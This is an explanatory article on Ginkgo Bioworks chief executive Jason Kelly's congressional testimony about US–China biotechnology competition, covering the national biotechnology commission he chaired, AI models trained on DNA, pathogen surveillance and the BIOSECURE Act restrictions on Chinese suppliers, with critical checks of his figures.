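# Jason Kelly on US–China competition in biotechnology

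## Who Jason Kelly is, and the first calls for a national strategy, 2020–2021

Jason Kelly is an American bioengineer and the chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers living cells for other firms. Since 2020 he has argued in Washington that China is gaining on the United States in biotechnology and that the US needs a national strategy in response. He later said that China was overtaking the US. He has degrees in chemical engineering and biology and a doctorate in biological engineering, all from MIT, according to a biography published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He founded Ginkgo in 2008 with three doctoral classmates and a professor.

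Companies hire Ginkgo much as they might hire a software developer. Bayer, for example, hired it for microbes that supply nitrogen to corn, and Roche for new antibiotics. Much of the work happens in an automated laboratory that Ginkgo calls its foundry, which covered about 200,000 square feet by 2021. The company went public that year and raised $1.6 billion, according to the biographical note to Kelly's *Teaming up to build our bio future*. Kelly (2024) wrote in *Growing Stakes*, his testimony for a House committee, that it had more than 1,200 employees by March 2024. Ginkgo sells what Kelly recommends, so the company would gain from more public money for the field and from federal orders for its products.

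### Programming cells

Synthetic biology means designing and writing DNA so that cells make a chosen product or do a chosen task. Kelly compares it to software. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, A, T, C and G. A sequencing machine reads the string, a synthesis machine prints new ones, and a living cell runs the code. His usual example is the Impossible Burger, a veggie burger that seems to bleed. The maker takes the gene for a heme protein, the kind of molecule that makes blood red, and puts a printed copy into yeast. The yeast grows in tanks, as in a brewery, but produces heme instead of beer. Making products by growing engineered cells is called biomanufacturing. Developing the cells is the expensive part, because a first design rarely works well. Engineers change the DNA, test the cells and repeat, and the foundry exists to run this cycle with robots.

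The bioeconomy is all economic activity based on biological technology, including medicine, farming, chemicals and materials. At a Senate hearing in 2020, Senator Cory Gardner read out a somewhat narrower definition from the National Academies, which ties the word to research and innovation in the life sciences. Both definitions are so broad that "leading the bioeconomy" is hard to define, since a country can be ahead in printing DNA but behind in making drugs.

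The distinction between small-molecule drugs and biologics matters throughout the debate. A small-molecule drug, such as acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, is a compact compound that chemists build from simpler chemicals. A biologic, such as insulin, is made by living cells and is usually a protein, far larger and more intricate than a small molecule. Drug companies once extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Since the early 1980s they have put the human insulin gene into microbes, grown the microbes in tanks and purified the insulin they produce. Kelly likes to point out that his father, who has type 1 diabetes, has depended on a genetically modified organism ever since. The production cell is itself valuable. Kelly told the review commission in 2021 that anyone who gets hold of an engineered cell can read its genome to learn how it works, and that cells copy themselves.

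### The Senate hearing of March 2020

Kelly testified on March 3, 2020 before a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. He barely mentioned China in his prepared statement. Kelly (2020), in *Testimony of Jason Kelly*, wrote that Britain and Germany had detailed bioeconomy strategies and that "near-peer competitors like China" had made huge investments. He thought American companies were ahead. Venture capitalists had put more than $12 billion into synthetic biology companies in ten years, most of it into firms in the United States. He worried about the next decade, when he expected the countries that moved first and reached the largest scale to win, as had happened with cars, airliners and semiconductors.

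The written request was for federal research money, with support for two bills. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology had held a hearing on one of them, the Engineering Biology Research and Development Act, a year earlier, titled *Engineering our Way to a Sustainable Bioeconomy* (2019). The subcommittee's chair, Haley Stevens, complained there that the United States had no national strategy while China had made the field a priority, as All Ag News reported in *House Hearing Focuses on Future of Biotech Research*. Kelly later made the same complaint.

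He was blunter under questioning. Gardner asked how to keep the technology from abuses such as China's use of DNA against the Uyghurs, according to the printed record, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Securing U.S. Leadership in the Bioeconomy* (2023). Kelly answered that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had become a dominant supplier of 5G networks, and that this was "not a place we want to get into with programming life". He cited an announcement the week before by BGI, a Chinese sequencing company formerly called the Beijing Genomics Institute, that it could read a human genome for $100, less than its American rival Illumina. "I do think we're in the midst of a race here," he said. An announced price is weak evidence that BGI had overtaken Illumina, and a year later Kelly himself described BGI as not quite Illumina's peer.

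Kelly also made two proposals that day. He wanted a national survey of the DNA of American plants, animals and microbes, modeled on the U.S. Geological Survey. He also said that the government could expand Small Business Innovation Research, a program of federal grants to small technology firms, a hundredfold and see it pay off. He argued that venture capitalists cannot judge whether a new laboratory technology works, but the experts who review federal grants can, so investors can treat a grant as evidence that the science is sound. He cited Ginkgo, which received $5 million to $10 million from federal programs and then raised $800 million in private capital. Ginkgo's history is reasonable evidence that grants can attract investors in this way, but one success cannot show that a hundredfold expansion would pay off.

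### The testimony of April 2021

Thirteen months later, on April 15, 2021, Kelly testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. In *Testimony of Jason Kelly*, Kelly (2021) now described China as a rival that was investing deliberately in research, key technologies and people. The commissioners had sent him questions in advance, mostly about Chinese policy, which partly explains the change in emphasis.

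Kelly's main example was again BGI. He wrote that China's State Development and Investment Corporation had made "a huge investment" in the company. The Reuters story behind this claim, which The Express Tribune ran as *Chinese state fund invests in gene firm BGI* (2021), concerns BGI Genomics, the group's listed subsidiary. According to The Standard's *State invests in DNA sequencing company BGI Genomics*, the subsidiary raised just over $300 million from several investors, including the state fund, so the fund's own share was smaller than that total. Kelly's broader point is better supported than this example. BGI had responded to American security agencies by saying that it had no Chinese government capital, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that several government-backed funds had invested in BGI and the related firm MGI, and that both rely mainly on the state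 to finance their operations and expansion.

Kelly cited the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese program that recruits scientists from abroad. He said, without giving numbers, that China had spent heavily to get foreign researchers to set up laboratories there.

His most distinctive argument was about non-human DNA, which he called the raw material of the bioeconomy. Every organism carries genes that make useful molecules, and a gene that evolved hundreds of millions of years ago now exists in slightly different versions across many species. An engineer who wants the best version has to read as many as possible, so a bigger collection is worth more. Kelly feared that BGI was building such a collection through donated equipment and its laboratories abroad.

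Kelly was relaxed about some things that later alarmed Washington. In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript *An Assessment of the CCP's Economic Ambitions, Plans, and Metrics of Success* (2021), a commissioner asks whether BGI's collection of human DNA data in the United States is a concern. Kelly thought the issue was "a little bit overblown." He said the data had great commercial value for finding drugs, but he doubted the more sinister uses. He was also not very worried about any critical material in his supply chain. He said the United States led in writing DNA and in laboratory automation, and his first recommendation was to make sure American suppliers could sell worldwide.

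### The claim that China spent twice as much

Kelly wrote in his testimony that China spent twice as much as the United States on synthetic biology research and development in 2020, and he repeated the claim aloud at the hearing. The written claim has two footnotes, but neither leads to a figure for synthetic biology.

The first footnote links to a CNBC story whose URL describes China's R&D spending reaching a record $378 billion. That figure covers research in all fields, and China's State Council published essentially the same total for 2020, about $377.7 billion. The second footnote cites the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2020), whose headline figure of $156.0 billion for fiscal year 2020 also covers all fields.

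The first number is about 2.4 times the second. This may be where "twice" came from, though Kelly never explained it. If so, the comparison is flawed, because it is not about synthetic biology and it sets all of China's spending, including by companies, against US federal spending alone. Businesses paid for 85 percent of American development work in 2018 and the federal government paid for 13 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

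When total R&D spending is compared like for like, the United States, not China, spent more in 2020, according to *China's R&D spending narrows gap with US, ranking second in world* (2021), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. American spending was about 3 percent of GDP, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sees slower R&D growth in 2020*. US GDP was roughly $21 trillion, so the country spent about $630 billion on R&D, around two thirds more than China.

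China may still have outspent the United States on synthetic biology in particular. Finding out would require deciding which projects qualify and counting them across many budgets in both countries (Kelly's 2020 statement names four American departments and agencies that had funded the field). Kelly's footnotes contain no such count, and the claim should not be relied on without one.

### Do small lags compound?

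Kelly closed his written testimony by arguing that when a technology improves exponentially, even a small lag in investment leads to "huge differences in where you end up in a few years".

A rough calculation from Kelly's own figures shows that even a short delay is costly. He told the Senate that reading a human genome cost $100 million in 2000 and that BGI was now offering it for $100. A millionfold fall in twenty years means the cost halved about once a year, since twenty halvings divide it by roughly a million. At that rate, a laboratory one year behind pays twice as much for the same work, and one three years behind pays eight times as much.

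But the gap does not widen by itself. If both countries move down the curve at the same speed, the one that starts a year late stays a year behind, and the ratio stays at two. For the gap to widen, being ahead has to make the leader improve faster. In his spoken remarks, Kelly gave a reason it might. Automated laboratories get cheaper per experiment as they run more experiments, and the same tools serve medicine, food and materials, so work should move toward a few large platforms, as it did in computing. The biggest platforms would then set the standards for everyone else.

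This is plausible, but it depends on how strong those scale effects are, and Kelly presented no data on that. His favorite example is evidence against the theory, because BGI started behind Illumina and, with state backing, came to advertise a lower price. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told a House committee in June 2025 that China had passed or would soon pass the United States in biotechnology education, foundational research, entrepreneurship and manufacturing. If Endy is right, Kelly's warning was sound, but the American lead of 2021 did not reinforce itself as his theory predicted, and sustained investment by a follower seems to have mattered more than a head start.

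### What Kelly asked for

The 2021 testimony contains five main requests to the government:

- Increase research funding "massively", so that companies get from idea to product before their money runs out.
- Train more people in the field, and get them to stay in the country afterwards.
- Give bio-based products priority in federal purchasing whenever they are available.
- Lead the writing of open international standards for storing and sharing non-human DNA sequences.
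- Make one person in the federal government responsible for a national biotechnology strategy, as in cyber policy.

Kelly called the last of these the most important. It was also the main advance on his position in 2020, when he had said only that "some central goals" would help and had pointed to federal policy on artificial intelligence as a model.

The request for open standards drew the best questions. Kelly wanted an "American Genome Project" to sequence every organism in the country, and he expected the owner of the largest database to set the terms for everyone: "if you want to use our data, you follow our rules." That is in tension with his written call for a multilateral system in place of national control, and with GenBank, the American database that already gives DNA sequences away. Commissioner Alex Wong pointed out that most biodiversity is in the tropics, in countries with little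 industry to exploit it, and asked why they would pool their genetic data when they could sell it, as others sell oil. Kelly agreed at once, although he had told the Senate a year earlier that the fifty states held 30 percent of the world's biodiversity. He said that access need not be free and that countries of origin should get a share of the proceeds, but admitted that he did not know how to arrange it.

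The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up part of this in *The Chinese Communist Party's Economic and Technological Ambitions* (2021), a section of its annual report that November. It urged Congress to have the Department of Energy plan a non-human counterpart to the Human Genome Project, along with a framework covering the rights of the countries that the DNA comes from. The commission also judged that the United States still led in most applications of synthetic biology, while Chinese firms received generous subsidies. It did not recommend putting one official in charge of biotechnology. Congress later turned to the missing strategy through the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Ginkgo Bioworks applauded that commission's creation, and Kelly went on to chair it.

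## The Commission and the March 2024 House hearing

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) through the defense policy act for fiscal year 2022. The Commission had to review advances in biotechnology and biomanufacturing and consider "the methods, means, and investments necessary to advance and secure" them, as quoted by Inside Defense. Its twelve members included serving senators and representatives, and it could only advise.

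Leaders of the armed services committees chose Kelly as chair around the end of 2022. The vice chair was Michelle Rozo, who had advised the president on biotechnology at the National Security Council, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections*. Kelly kept his job at Ginkgo. In February 2023, Meghana (2023) reported in *Ginkgo CEO chairs biotech commission, Medtronic overuse, & what's a 'free' vaccine?* that some ethics experts thought he had too many conflicts of interest. They were objecting to the arrangement itself, since the Commission had not yet issued a report.

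The Commission delivered an interim report that December and legislative proposals in May 2024. On September 12, 2024, Senator Todd Young of Indiana replaced Kelly as chair. Kelly said he was going back to "focusing all of my attention on Ginkgo". NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024) gives no other reason and does not mention conflicts of interest.

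Kelly gave the fullest statement of his case on March 7, 2024, six months before he left, when he testified before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He appeared alongside Tara O'Toole of In-Q-Tel, which invests in startups useful to US security agencies, and Charles Clancy of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. Kelly said he was speaking as Ginkgo's chief executive and not for the Commission. He thought his industry would be surprised to find itself in a national security debate, and he told it not to ignore that debate. He also thought both governments could lower tensions by being clear about where they compete and where they might cooperate. The three parts of his case were manufacturing, AI and biosecurity.

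### The shift in biologics manufacturing

During the pandemic, Americans worried about running short of antibiotics. These are small molecules, an eighty-year-old technology. Over fifty years, the factories that make their ingredients had moved largely to China and, to a lesser extent, India. Kelly said production of biologics had started to move the same way. In 2018 the United States made 35 percent of the world's biologics, the European Union 33 percent and China 7 percent. By 2022 the American share, which Kelly corrected to the North American share, was 30 percent, Europe's was about the same as before, and China's was 15 percent. He wanted to act early because keeping an industry is much easier than winning it back, as the country had learned with semiconductors.

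Kelly gave no source for these shares. He spoke of where the world's biologics "were made", which suggests output, but the closest published figures measure capacity, the volume of the tanks available for growing cells. BioProcess International's *Worldwide Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Capacity Analysis*, whose figures appear to be for 2018, gives the United States and Canada 6 million of the world's 16.5 million liters (37 percent) and China 870,000 (about 5 percent). A later count, in BioProcess International's *Total Global Capacity Finally Shows Improved Productivity*, gives the United States and Canada 5.5 million of 17.4 million liters (31.7 percent) and China 1.8 million (about 10 percent). The trend matches Kelly's but the percentages differ, so he probably took his from somewhere else. In figures BDO published for tanks of mammalian cells, which show the trend over a longer period,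 North America's share of world capacity fell from 57 percent in 2012 to 38 percent in 2022, while Asia's rose from 11 to 24 percent.

On Kelly's figures, North America's share of world biologics production fell from 35 percent in 2018 to 30 percent in 2022, but its production still grew if world production rose by more than about 17 percent in those four years. For example, if the world made 100 units in 2018, North America made 35. Those 35 units would be 30 percent of the 2022 total if the world made about 117 units that year.

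It is not clear that American capacity fell. CPHI Online's *Europe predicted to surpass the US in biologic manufacturing capacity by 2023* reports a forecast that the world's mammalian cell capacity would grow from nearly 4,400 to nearly 6,400 kiloliters between 2018 and 2023. At that rate, world capacity would have grown by about 35 percent over four years, and North American capacity by some 16 percent, even as North America lost share. BioProcess International's broader count, which includes vaccine plants and factories below Western manufacturing standards, rose by only about 5 percent, and its North American portion fell by 8 percent. GEN's *Friend Shoring Trend Trickles to Biopharma Manufacturing* reports that American mammalian capacity grew slowly between 2017 and 2022. All these figures measure tank volume, and output may have changed differently because plants can stand half idle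 and better cells produce more drug per liter.

There is therefore good evidence that China's share is rising, but not that the United States is declining in absolute terms. By Kelly's figures, North America's share was still twice China's in 2022.

Kelly proposed a milder remedy than the committee's mood suggested. He said that if a Chinese manufacturer wanted to build its plant in the United States, "we'd love to have it", because a drug factory does not offer the same opportunities for spying as a telephone network. He cared about where the plant was located. He also expected demand to drive much of the growth in manufacturing, since drugs with hundreds of millions of users, like the new obesity treatments, might require a hundred or a thousand times as much manufacturing as today.

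### Teaching models to read DNA

Kelly told the committee that AI could disrupt biology more than it disrupts work with human language. A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, with nothing about English built in. Its developers feed it a sentence with a word missing and have it predict the word, and the training process changes the weights when the prediction is bad. After billions of sentences the network can write English, but the procedure doesn't depend on the text being English. A gene is often about 1,000 letters long and runs from start to end like a paragraph, so developers can hide part of it and train the same sort of network to fill in the gap.

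Kelly then argued that such models should overtake people in DNA long before they do so in law or English. People invented contracts and are good at them, so a model that drafts one has a high standard to meet. In early 2024 he compared the results to the work of a high school student at a law firm. People are very bad at reading and writing DNA, so a model should surpass them more easily there.

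This is probably right but less impressive than it sounds, because people cannot do the task at all, so a model could beat them even if most of its designs failed. Predicting hidden letters teaches a network what natural genes look like. To learn what a gene does, it also needs labeled data, meaning sequences paired with laboratory measurements, such as the shape of the protein each sequence encodes. Those measurements are expensive.

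Kelly knew this, and most of his AI proposals were about data. He said early successes in protein design came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, and biology has few other collections like it. He suggested that drug companies pool their safety data on failed drugs, so that models could learn to predict harm before a clinical trial. O'Toole thought commercial secrecy, more than privacy, was the main obstacle to pooling. Kelly's other proposal for getting data was automated laboratories, and *Written Testimony of Jason Kelly* (Kelly, 2024) describes Ginkgo's foundry as a "data factory" for generative AI.

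Representative Seth Moulton asked whether this was a winner-take-all contest, in which the firm with the best data designs the best DNA and everyone goes to it, as they go to Google. "Very much correct, in my opinion," Kelly said. He was applying to AI his 2021 argument that the owner of the largest database sets the terms. His own examples fit this argument poorly, because the Protein Data Bank is open to everyone, and so was ImageNet, the set of labeled pictures he credited for AI image models. Open collections speed up a whole field, including rivals, and give their owner little power to exclude anybody. A government that wants leverage has to restrict access, which loses some of the research that made the data worth collecting.

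Kelly also said that the "ChatGPT moment" for DNA models had not happened yet but that he expected it in the next two years, or by March 2026. He thought it imperative that the United States get there first. He did not say what would count as such a moment. In April 2025, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) still put it in the future. In July 2026, NSCEB (2026) was arguing for more DNA sequencing so that "future AI models" would have the data they need for breakthroughs. The Commission was campaigning for bills at the time and had little reason to say that the data problem was solved, but its documents still suggest that Kelly's date was too early.

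Kelly told the committee that Ginkgo would start moving into Biofab1, a new building of 250,000 square feet, in early 2025 and increase its capacity to generate biological data at least tenfold. He likened Biofab1 to a data center and cited it while arguing that the United States led in laboratory automation. The expansion was still a plan, so it was not evidence that the capacity existed. NSCEB's August newsletter (2026) reported that the National Science Foundation had since announced $400 million for a network of public laboratories of this kind, called "AI-programmable cloud laboratories", which researchers can use from anywhere. The Commission had recommended such a network.

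### Watching for viruses

At the end of the hearing, the chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked each witness what they would do with a magic wand. Kelly said he would have the government treat biosecurity as an intelligence problem as well as a public health one, and monitor viruses genetically all over the world. He said Covid had killed over a million Americans and cost more than $10 trillion, and he called the inability to establish where the virus came from the largest intelligence failure since 9/11.

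Ginkgo was already running a small system of this kind with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The program collects wastewater from planes after they land and sequences the genetic material in it. According to Kelly's written testimony, sampling at six American airports found a Covid variant 42 days before it appeared in US clinics. (In the hearing he said 40 days and identified the variant as BA.2.) Kelly, who grew up in Florida, compared this with tracking hurricanes. Forecasters detect hurricanes off the coast of Africa, but the country learns of a new virus when sick people fill its hospitals.

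Six weeks of warning would be valuable, but Kelly cited no data for that figure in either statement, and it comes from a single variant he chose as an example. The system's usual lead time and how often it misses something matter more. The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it.

For the intelligence side of the proposal, Kelly suggested extending monitoring beyond airports to sites near high-security laboratories, refugee camps and conflict zones, where it might show whether a country was leaking pathogens. He said many countries relied on Chinese companies to detect viruses, which raised the same worry he had expressed about BGI's donated equipment. Ginkgo was also building a tool for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to detect whether a microbe has been engineered and where in its genome. An engineered virus may well have come from a laboratory,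 so such a tool is directly relevant to the question of origin that Covid left open.

Two years later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) judged that the US system was "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. That supports Kelly's account of the problem, though not necessarily aircraft wastewater monitoring as the solution.

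Biological weapons were the one area where Kelly wanted to work with Beijing. Both countries have signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Both also have nuclear weapons, so neither would gain if a much cheaper weapon of mass killing became common. He argued that AI was making the technology easier for others to use, which gave the two governments a shared interest in keeping it from terrorists and other non-state groups. He suggested that they could cooperate on a global monitoring regime.

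Clancy was doubtful, saying that trust had eroded even on pandemics, which everyone should want to work on together. Kelly's own proposals added a further difficulty, because he wanted a monitoring network that could reveal leaks from foreign laboratories and the sophistication of their research programs. China would be among its obvious targets, and Beijing would have good reason to see that as spying. Cooperation would probably need a separate system whose data both sides could check. O'Toole did not think it credible that AI would soon let anyone anywhere make a perfect pathogen, and she worried that such fears would hold back useful work. The Commission later kept a cautious version of the idea of cooperation, with biosafety standards developed alongside other countries, "including China where prudent".

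### Rules for engineered crops and microbes

Kelly's complaint about farming concerned American rules more than China. He told the committee that about 90 percent of American biotechnology startups work on drugs and perhaps less than 5 percent on agriculture. He blamed rules from the 1980s, when regulators did not yet know how dangerous the technology was and set roughly similar requirements for a new drug and a genetic change to a plant. A successful drug earns enough to justify years of review, but most improved plants do not, so investors stay away even though research on plants goes faster than research on people.

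Kelly described a similar problem with microbes, using Ginkgo's nitrogen project with Bayer as his example. He said each engineered microbe that crosses a state line needs its own regulatory process. This was reasonable when making one took great effort, he said, but Ginkgo now made tens or hundreds of thousands of designs a week.

The microbe example is stronger because the rule clearly causes the cost. With crops, low earnings would deter some investors under any rules. Lighter review could also weaken public trust, which Kelly himself considered the industry's most important asset. He had once argued in the New York Times for labeling genetically modified food, and received hate mail from a Nobel laureate for it. He reasoned that people who ask for a label distrust those in charge, and that refusing only confirms their suspicion.

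Reform has been slow. When a congressman asked how federal agencies had reacted to the Commission's suggestions for tidying up their overlapping duties, Kelly said "a bit prickly". In the summer of 2026, the House Appropriations Committee was still asking the White House budget office to report on overlaps and gaps in biotechnology regulation. The Commission has also continued its work on agriculture, and it released a paper on fertilizer in October 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply*).

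### The report of April 2025

The Commission published its main report seven months after Kelly left. Young and Rozo wrote in the preface that a little over a year earlier, when Kelly was still chair, the Commission had thought the United States was ahead. They now believed it was falling behind in key areas. The Commission wrote in the report that the country had three years to act.

NSCEB asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to draw more private capital into the industry. Its leading recommendations to Congress include:

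- A National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, under a director whom the president appoints.
- An investment fund for technology startups that matter to national security, with a manager from outside government.
- A network of plants where companies can try out production at larger scale before they sell anything.
- Simpler routes to market, with exemptions for familiar products.
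- A "Web of Biological Data", a single point of entry through which researchers can reach high-quality data.
- A ban on certain Chinese suppliers for companies that work with the health department or national security agencies.

Much of this matches what Kelly had proposed. The coordination office fits his 2021 request for one person in charge, and the data and regulatory proposals are similar to those in his testimony. The report's tone is harsher than his, though. It describes a scenario in which China withholds a cancer cure during a crisis over Taiwan, and it warns of genetically enhanced "super-soldiers".

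According to the report's summary, China's biopharmaceutical research spending rose 400-fold over the past decade. That requires growth of about 82 percent a year for ten years, which is possible only from a tiny starting point, so the figure is little help in comparing the two countries' spending now. According to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), the Commission finished the report in 2024, before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding to elite universities and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs. An extra $3 billion a year would partly have to make up for cuts that the Commission had not foreseen.

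### What Congress has enacted

The first results came from the proposals of May 2024, so Kelly can claim some credit for them. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) reported that Congress had included some of the proposals, all concerning the Department of Defense, in the December 2024 defense policy act.

President Trump signed the next annual act, which contained further biotechnology provisions, in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026). The act also included the BIOSECURE Act. A more modest section requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on the security implications of biotechnology and propose improvements to its own strategy, according to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*.

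By August 1, 2026, NSCEB counted 26 provisions in law that reflected its recommendations "either in full or in part", and 32 separate bills that members had introduced. The Commission is measuring its own success here, and it counts a required report the same as a new program. The count also does not show how much of the $15 billion Congress has supplied.

Several of the larger ideas were still bills that summer, including the Web of Biological Data and the scale-up plants. America's Living Library Act, also still a bill, would direct the Interior Department to collect and sequence animals, plants, fungi and microbes from public lands. Kelly had asked for a "national parks genome project" at the 2024 hearing, and Ginkgo has endorsed the bill. More provisions were in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which by mid-October had passed the full House but only the committee stage in the Senate,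 according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

The coordination office has made less progress than its place at the top of the list suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* notes that members introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would coordinate federal work on biotechnology, soon after the report came out. In August 2026 the Commission was still describing the benefits such an office would bring. A month later, in an interview with Maddox (2026), *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*, Young was still arguing for a biotechnology leader in the White House whom the president would listen to.

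## The BIOSECURE Act and Chinese suppliers, 2024–2026

One of the Commission's recommendations, a ban on certain Chinese suppliers, had been before Congress since early 2024 as the BIOSECURE Act. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the hearing where Kelly testified that March, sponsored the first House bill. Three Democrats and another Republican cosponsored it, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *To prohibit contracting with certain biotechnology providers, and for other purposes*. The sponsors argued that Beijing wants to dominate the industry and can force Chinese companies to hand over their data. JD Supra's *BIOSECURE Act Aims to Restrict Funding* explains that they wanted to stop American tax money from going to those companies and keep Americans' genetic data from the Chinese government.

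Three of the five companies named in the 2024 bill, BGI, MGI and Complete Genomics, work in DNA sequencing. The other two, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics, do contract research and manufacturing for drug companies. A Senate committee approved the bill the day before Kelly testified, but Congress left it out of that year's defense policy act and did not pass it separately, according to Covington's *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment* (2025). The Senate added a new version to the next defense bill in October 2025, and President Trump signed the defense bill on December 18, 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025).

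The enacted text names none of the five companies, according to Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026). Instead, it requires the White House budget office to draw up a list of "biotechnology companies of concern."

### How the Act works

A company can get onto the budget office's list in two ways. The first applies to companies on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", called the 1260H list after the section of law that requires it. If the budget office finds that one of these companies deals in biotechnology equipment or services, it becomes a company of concern. The budget office can also add a company that is not on the Pentagon's list, but it must find that the company is controlled by a foreign adversary's government or acts for one, has some involvement in biotechnology equipment or services, and poses a risk to national security.

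Once the prohibitions take effect, federal agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a listed company. They also may not contract with anyone who uses such equipment or services to carry out the contract, and similar limits apply to grants and loans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig stresses in *BIOSECURE Act Update* that the restrictions depend on whether the use falls within federally funded work. There is no exemption for early research.

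If the budget office lists MGI, a university could not use an MGI machine to run samples for a project funded by a federal grant, but it could use the same machine for a privately funded project. If the office lists WuXi AppTec, a drug company could still have WuXi make a pill that Medicare pays for, because the Act does not cover reimbursement by Medicare and Medicaid, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"*. The same company could not use WuXi for laboratory work under a federal contract to develop a vaccine. The ban also covers what a contractor knowingly gets through subcontractors, so contractors will have to ask which suppliers their subcontractors use.

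The act exempts some intelligence activities, health care overseas, declared public health emergencies, and genetic and similar data that anyone can obtain or buy. Agency heads can grant waivers, but they need the budget director's approval and must notify Congress.

The timetable is slow. These are the latest dates by which each step should happen, as Greenberg Traurig calculates them:

| Latest date | Step |
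|---|---|
| December 18, 2026 | The budget office publishes its first list |
| June 2027 | It issues guidance on applying the prohibitions |
| June 2028 | The government revises its purchasing rules |
| August–September 2028 | The prohibitions take effect |
| About mid-2033 | Protection for older contracts ends |

That protection lets work continue for five years under contracts that predate the prohibitions. It does not apply to companies already on the Pentagon's list when Trump signed the Act, including BGI and MGI entities. An American laboratory that relies on their machines could therefore have to switch about five years before a drug company that relies on WuXi AppTec.

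As of early December 2026, the Act is law but its prohibitions have not yet taken effect. Other measures have moved faster. Since June 30, 2026, a separate law has barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with companies on its own list, and a year later the ban will also cover those companies' goods and services anywhere in a contractor's supply chain. In October, the Department of Homeland Security banned imports from BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and Shenzhen BGI Technology over alleged ties to forced labor in Xinjiang, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026). That same month, the Treasury proposed limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology, as Liu (2026) reported in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*.

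### The case of WuXi AppTec

The Pentagon declined to put WuXi AppTec on its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2025, according to a complaint the company later filed in court (WuXi AppTec, 2026). Congress then changed the criteria. In February 2026 the Pentagon prepared a notice that named the company but withdrew it, and a press officer told Pharma Manufacturing, "We have nothing to announce" (*Pentagon adds WuXi AppTec to list of 'Chinese military companies'*). The Pentagon listed the company on June 8. It gave its reasons in one sentence of the notice, claiming that China's overseer of state-owned companies indirectly owned WuXi AppTec and that the company had indirect affiliations with China's defense science agency and the People's Liberation Army.

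WuXi AppTec sued within days, and on August 7 a federal court in Washington barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continued. The Pentagon's evidence was poor. It had cited a 5.32 percent stake held by a Chinese state aviation company's fund, but that figure was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi AppTec. The fund owned about 0.001 percent of WuXi AppTec. The Pentagon had also relied on government approvals for research studies, but these named WuXi AppTec only as an outside laboratory, not as one of the institutions doing the research.

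The Pentagon took WuXi AppTec off its list in November, Yicai Global reported in *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026). *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang Weilan, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the official notice said the removal was "without prejudice to relisting". The court held that the Pentagon's evidence did not support its conclusion, though better evidence might still do so. The ruling did not establish that WuXi AppTec has no military ties. At the 2024 hearing, Gallagher had made a different allegation, that the company ran a genetic testing center set up in coordination with the Chinese military. The budget office, which was not a party to the case, can still name WuXi AppTec based on its own findings.

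The listing did damage long before any ban could apply. The court heard evidence that customers had canceled contracts and moved programs to competitors within weeks. The wider trade may be less affected. Julie Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese pharmaceutical firms’ cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist* that analysts expected multinational drug makers to keep working with Chinese companies because the Chinese companies had lower costs.

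### What Kelly said about Chinese suppliers

Kelly did not mention the bill in his written or spoken testimony in March 2024, although Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi both brought it up at the hearing. His position on it therefore has to be inferred from his comments on related questions.

The closest Kelly came to endorsing the bill was his answer when Gallagher asked all three witnesses for a yes or no on whether tax money should go to Chinese biotech companies "that commit human rights violations and work with the Chinese military". Kelly answered, "Commit human rights violations, no." O'Toole and Clancy just said no. Kelly may have left out the military deliberately, since a company can have military ties without taking part in abuses, or he may have just been giving a quick answer to a long question. Gallagher took it as a plain no and went on to praise the bill.

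Kelly spoke more openly about BGI. He cited a September 2023 Washington Post investigation that found BGI had been building sequencing laboratories in more than 20 countries in the name of Covid testing. Gallagher asked whether this resembled Huawei's approach in telecoms, which was to offer a complete, heavily subsidized package. "Very much so, yes," Kelly said. He added that the state had paid for the facilities and that "once they're in, it's hard for us to get in."

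The comparison is reasonable up to a point. Replacing a sequencing laboratory's machines is much easier than replacing a national phone network. But the machines need chemicals, software and servicing, often from the company that made them, so a laboratory that accepts a free machine can still depend on that company for years.

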